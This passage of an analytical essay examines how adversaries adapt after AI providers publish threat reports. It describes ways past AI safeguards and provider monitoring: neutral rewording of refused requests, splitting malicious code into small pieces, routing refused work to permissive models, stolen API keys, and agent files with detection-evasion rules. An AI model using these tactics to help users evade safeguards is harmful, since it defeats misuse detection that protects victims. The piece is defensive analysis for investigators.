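Companies have the least reason to include their own errors. A useful list of errors would cover reversed bans, withdrawn indicators, and conclusions the company no longer holds. It would also clear up small discrepancies. For example, the June report contains a single impact rating, Category One, which means activity on one platform with no sign of spread. But it also says that the data centre operators' content appeared on several platforms, and CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2. The likeliest explanation is that each campaign had its own rating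 and the report printed only one, but readers can't confirm this.

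## How adversaries adapt by cleaning their prompts or changing tools

Adversaries can read threat reports, and they learn from refusals and bans. They can remove names, purposes and other revealing details from their prompts. They can hide who they are, or spread their work over several services so that no company sees all of it. They can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can see what they do. The published cases contain some evidence of all four, though providers mostly notice the attempts to evade detection that failed.

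### Sanitising

The clearest examples come from people who had already told the model what they wanted. The user in Bangui had Claude score articles by the radio station's staff, partly on political criteria, and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political part of the score, the user gave it a neutral name and carried on, according to Anthropic. The people behind the Malaysian election platform bargained over softer wording for the same work after Claude refused some of their requests.

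Rewording a request may get it past a model that evaluates each request separately, but it doesn't help much against an investigator, because the first version is still in the log. Rewording can also be evidence of intent, since someone who renames a political loyalty score presumably knows what it is for. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour, not isolated exchanges. An adversary who writes neutrally from the first message is much harder to catch, because the investigator has no blunt version to compare it with.

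Adversaries often clean text to deceive someone other than the provider. In several influence operations, users removed codenames from material before delivering it, but the codenames were still in their chats. A purchasing manager in Moscow, probably buying for Russian government and defence customers, had Claude write to suppliers on behalf of an unnamed research organisation. In briefings for the director, the manager described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Suppliers would have seen only a routine price request, but Anthropic could also see the briefings.

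It's also hard to sanitise paperwork without losing the benefit of using a model. Someone who wants a briefing polished has to supply the briefing, and replacing every name and restoring them later takes time. A scammer who wants help with a letter demanding money has to leave the demand in. Code is easier to disguise, because the same function may be useful in a harmless program. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but its safeguards were less reliable when the hacker broke the work into smaller pieces.

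An organisation can also clean prompts for careless staff. People linked to an Iranian opposition group in exile shared an AI agent whose memory files contained lists of banned words and instructions for avoiding detection. An employee using such an agent could follow the rules without reading them. But the agent has to read the files, so the provider receives the rules too.

### Hiding identity

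People in Russia, Iran and China have to disguise their location to use ChatGPT or Claude, so a VPN is poor evidence that someone has read a threat report. The users behind three Iranian propaganda operations signed up for Claude with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in their conversations. They seem to have thought of Anthropic's checks as an obstacle to getting in, without considering that somebody might read what they wrote once they were in.

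Investigators have more trouble when adversaries use someone else's access. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties used only stolen API keys for a month, so the hacker's activity was mixed with that of the keys' owners. Another account belonged to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. An automated summary of that account's history would treat them all as one person. Investigators would first have to separate the customers, and might read the chats of several innocent ones in the process.

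Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. This should stop casual offenders but will probably do less against organised criminals, since one group Anthropic caught was already mass-producing verified accounts on other companies' platforms.

### Spreading work over several services

Many adversaries who use several models probably aren't trying to hide. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to play about 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio used another model to suggest replies for the real people it had hired to make the apps look authentic, and a third to edit profile pictures. It may have chosen each model because it suited the job.

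The effect on investigators is much the same as if the studio had divided the work to deceive them. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play app's, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money from the deception. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies so that each could act on the part it could see.

Other adversaries split their work between models according to what each will refuse. One operator ran a platform for life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and designed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic would mainly see the parts of a project that looked harmless. In May 2026, it banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

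Politology, the former Wagner branch, also used more than one provider. According to Lautman, investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner reported in July 2026 that it had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. They relied on subscription invoices, which neither AI company had supplied.

### Moving to open-weight models

The best-known example of an adversary continuing without a provider's help is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to assist. In a monthly report, the user who had asked ChatGPT for the campaign plan claimed that teams in their province had experimented with two open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the user claimed only that the teams had experimented with these models.

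Public evidence supports part of the story. One account that posted the campaign's hashtag on Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. So somebody probably used another image generator, though it could have been an ordinary online service. But after ChatGPT refused to help, the user seems to have taken only the planning elsewhere, since they kept bringing ChatGPT status reports.

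Anthropic has firmer evidence from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform writes its reports on individuals with models that run on local machines. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's engineering help, but the platform kept working. A Chinese military researcher likewise ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences.

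The division of labour in Mali makes sense for the adversary because the consultant needed a strong model for the difficult engineering, while the agency could keep its most sensitive data on its own machines. If other adversaries do the same, a provider may see how they build a system but learn little about whom they use it against.

### Why many adversaries haven't changed

OpenAI's report on the Takaichi campaign made news around the world in February 2026, giving anyone running a similar operation good reason to stop pasting internal reports into ChatGPT. Yet in October OpenAI published two more such cases: the Russians behind "Dark Clark" and the Iranians with seven invented journalists, who also used ChatGPT for internal reports, as Antoniuk noted.

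A case published in October may contain much older chats, so the dates of the chats matter. According to Bot Mutiny, one Russian document described the school hoax of May 2026, so its author was still using ChatGPT for internal reports at least two months after the publicity. The Iranian reports and the work reports from OpenAI's June cases have no published dates, so they are weaker evidence that adversaries ignored the publicity.

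Convenience is probably a large part of why adversaries keep using hosted models. Anyone can edit a report with one in a browser, whereas a local model needs a suitable computer and somebody to maintain it. Closed models are also generally better. The Chinese operators in the June cases used American AI to attack American AI policy, although China makes strong models of its own. OpenAI called this ironic and said it could not determine the reason.

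Staff at a security agency may also ignore its rules and use forbidden foreign chatbots, as employees at ordinary companies do. An officer who uses one finishes the weekly report early, while the whole organisation suffers if the operation is exposed.

The penalty for getting caught is also often small. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities on a huge scale through fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set. A propagandist in Russia or Iran may also lose little more than an account.

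But none of this shows that few adversaries have learned to be careful, because the ones who have are no longer in the sample. Suppose 100 groups paste candid reports into a chatbot one year. The next year, after a scandal, twice as many groups are using AI, but half of them are careful. The provider can still find 100 careless groups, so it may conclude that nothing has changed, although there are now another 100 it doesn't see.

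The groups that remain visible may also be the less capable ones. In biological misuse, Anthropic considers openly stated bad intentions a sign that an actor isn't very sophisticated. The October evidence also concerns Russians and Iranians, while the February report was about a Chinese user. It would be a much better test to see whether that user's colleagues changed their habits, but we don't know if they did.

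### What a source is worth

If publishing a case makes adversaries more careful, the provider loses information it would otherwise have received. A simple model shows how large that loss could be. Suppose an account yields 10 units of intelligence a month, where a unit might be one finding that somebody can act on. Each month, there is a 0.9 probability that the source survives, meaning that the user is still there and still writing candidly the next month. The expected total is:

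10 + 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100

If publishing cuts the monthly survival probability to 0.7, the total falls to 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33. To be worthwhile, publishing would have to bring more than 67 units of benefit, for example by helping victims protect themselves or helping social networks remove fake accounts.

| Monthly survival (invented numbers) | Value if nothing is published | Value after publishing | Loss |
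|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.85 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The first and last rows have the same drop of 0.2, but the loss is more than ten times as large for the long-lived source. A provider therefore loses little by publishing a case about scammers who abandon their accounts every few weeks anyway, and much more by publishing one about a patient adversary group that has written candid reports for a year.

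The model is misleading if the provider is going to ban the account anyway, which it usually is. A banned account yields nothing more whether or not the provider publishes, so publishing doesn't cause the 67-unit loss. The loss from publishing comes from other adversaries who read the report. Suppose it lowers the survival probability of 20 other sources from 0.9 to 0.89. Each loses about 9 units of value, a change too small to notice in a single account, but together they lose about 180, far more than the value of the original source. A provider should therefore think hardest about which details would help adversaries it hasn't caught yet.

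The model also leaves out the harm an account does while it stays open, and it does not distinguish a user who leaves from one who stays but cleans their prompts. If the account survives just as long but yields only 3 units a month, its value falls to 30, and the provider may not realise it is missing anything. If the user starts planting false reports, the account could be worse than having no source.

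### What happened with encrypted phones

Police faced a similar problem with companies that sold phones modified for encrypted messaging, many of them to criminals. In the spring of 2020, French police, working with the Dutch, broke into the network of one of these companies, EncroChat, and read its users' messages for about two months. EncroChat noticed in June and told its customers to get rid of their phones.

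Many of them moved to a competitor called Sky ECC. By early 2021, Belgian, Dutch and French police were reading messages there too. After they acted against Sky ECC in March, more criminals turned to ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. According to the FBI, ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users to nearly 9,000 within a few months. In June 2021, the FBI and its partners revealed the operation and announced more than 800 arrests.

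The criminals had good evidence that police could read such messages, but many of them bought another phone of the same kind. Some users of AI services behave similarly, such as the Kenyan operator who was active on both ChatGPT and Claude. Switching to a Chinese service doesn't guarantee privacy from American companies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, but their data went to Anthropic.

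Unlike the FBI's ANOM, this was not designed as a trap. Anthropic says the two companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and they may well stop now that Anthropic has exposed them.

The phone networks are an encouraging precedent for investigators, but a limited one. Criminals needed phones that worked with their partners' phones, so large groups had to move together, and they had few networks to choose from. A propagandist can use any model, whatever their colleagues use. The phone networks also depended on central servers that police could get into, while a model on a private computer needs no outside server.

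Even the police's advantage faded. By September 2024, Europol, the EU's police agency, was describing a fragmented market in which criminals were turning to smaller or custom-built tools. AI users can switch tools much more easily because they can download a capable model for free.

### Whether displacement is a gain

Pushing an adversary to another tool can still be worthwhile if that tool is worse. Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported country planning risky experiments on bird flu. The company's safeguards had confined the work to two of its weakest models, which it estimates gave only limited, mostly clerical help. Although this is Anthropic's own estimate, the safeguards do seem to have reduced the help the researcher received.

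Pushing an adversary to an equally good model achieves much less. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. It gave up on Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and the top model of another American company, whose protections it considered weaker. Zhipu could still collect what it wanted elsewhere.

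Open-weight models limit what any provider can achieve by refusing requests or banning users. The best of them are now only some months behind the best closed models. If the gap is six months, a hacker who loses access to every closed model can still use roughly what the best-equipped hackers had half a year ago. If lone hackers can already do the work of a skilled team, as Anthropic found, a six-month setback may not take that ability away. The hacker has to spend time and money setting up the model, but anyone who has a model's files can also retrain it to refuse less, which partly makes up for the lower quality.

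Copying may be keeping the gap between hosted and downloadable models small. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between Claude and accounts it attributes to Alibaba from May to July 2026, and says the company used Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen models. Alibaba has released many Qwen models for anyone to download. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in making this accusation. If the accusation is true, a provider that stops such copying also gives adversaries less reason to switch to models on their own machines.

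The gap hardly matters for paperwork, because an open-weight model from two years ago can tidy up a status report or translate a romance scammer's letter well enough. Unfortunately, such paperwork has also given investigators some of their best evidence, including the hashtag in the Takaichi case and the victim lists in "Date Bait". The adversaries with the most revealing uploads may therefore be the ones who can switch tools with the least loss.

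The provider should still close their accounts, but for this reason it should be discreet about how it caught them, and sometimes publish later. It can worry less about driving hackers away, because they lose more when they have to use a weaker model.

### How to measure adaptation

So far, the evidence on both sides consists of individual cases. A provider could improve on this by measuring how candid its confirmed adversaries are. Every three months, reviewers who don't know the dates would sample these accounts and record whether the user had named an employer, a purpose or a target. The provider could then compare the results from before and after a major report.

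It would also need a comparison group. Suppose that, after a report on China, the share of candid accounts falls from 60% to 40% among Chinese influence operations and from 60% to 55% among other operations. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the report caused about 15 points of the 20-point fall. But the other operations may have reacted to the report too, in which case its effect is larger than 15 points.

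This method misses the accounts that the provider never finds. Tips from outsiders offer a partial check, because they usually don't depend on what the user typed. When a tip leads to a hostile account, the provider should see whether its classifiers had already flagged it. If they flagged eight out of ten such accounts last year and only four out of ten this year, adversaries may be sanitising their prompts more. The drop could also be chance with numbers this small, so companies would have to pool their results.

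The classifiers may also have become worse. To check, staff can run the old and new versions on the same set of past hostile conversations. They can then rewrite those conversations in neutral language and see how many the classifiers still catch. This would show how much the provider misses when adversaries sanitise their prompts, though not how many adversaries do so.

To detect a move to other tools, investigators have to look at what adversaries publish. A social network that removes a set of fake accounts could send their posts to several AI companies, and each could search its logs for matches. If fewer posts match each year while just as many seem to be AI-generated, adversaries are probably using models that none of those companies can monitor. The search would miss text that a company has already deleted or that an adversary has edited heavily, and software for detecting AI writing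 makes many mistakes.

Providers can also track groups that return after a ban, recording how long they stayed away and what they changed. Groups that are not seen again are the hardest to study because they may have stopped using AI, moved to a private model or hidden better. Leaked files and court evidence can sometimes show which of these happened. Politology's invoices showed which AI services it was paying for, and later records could show whether it cancelled them.
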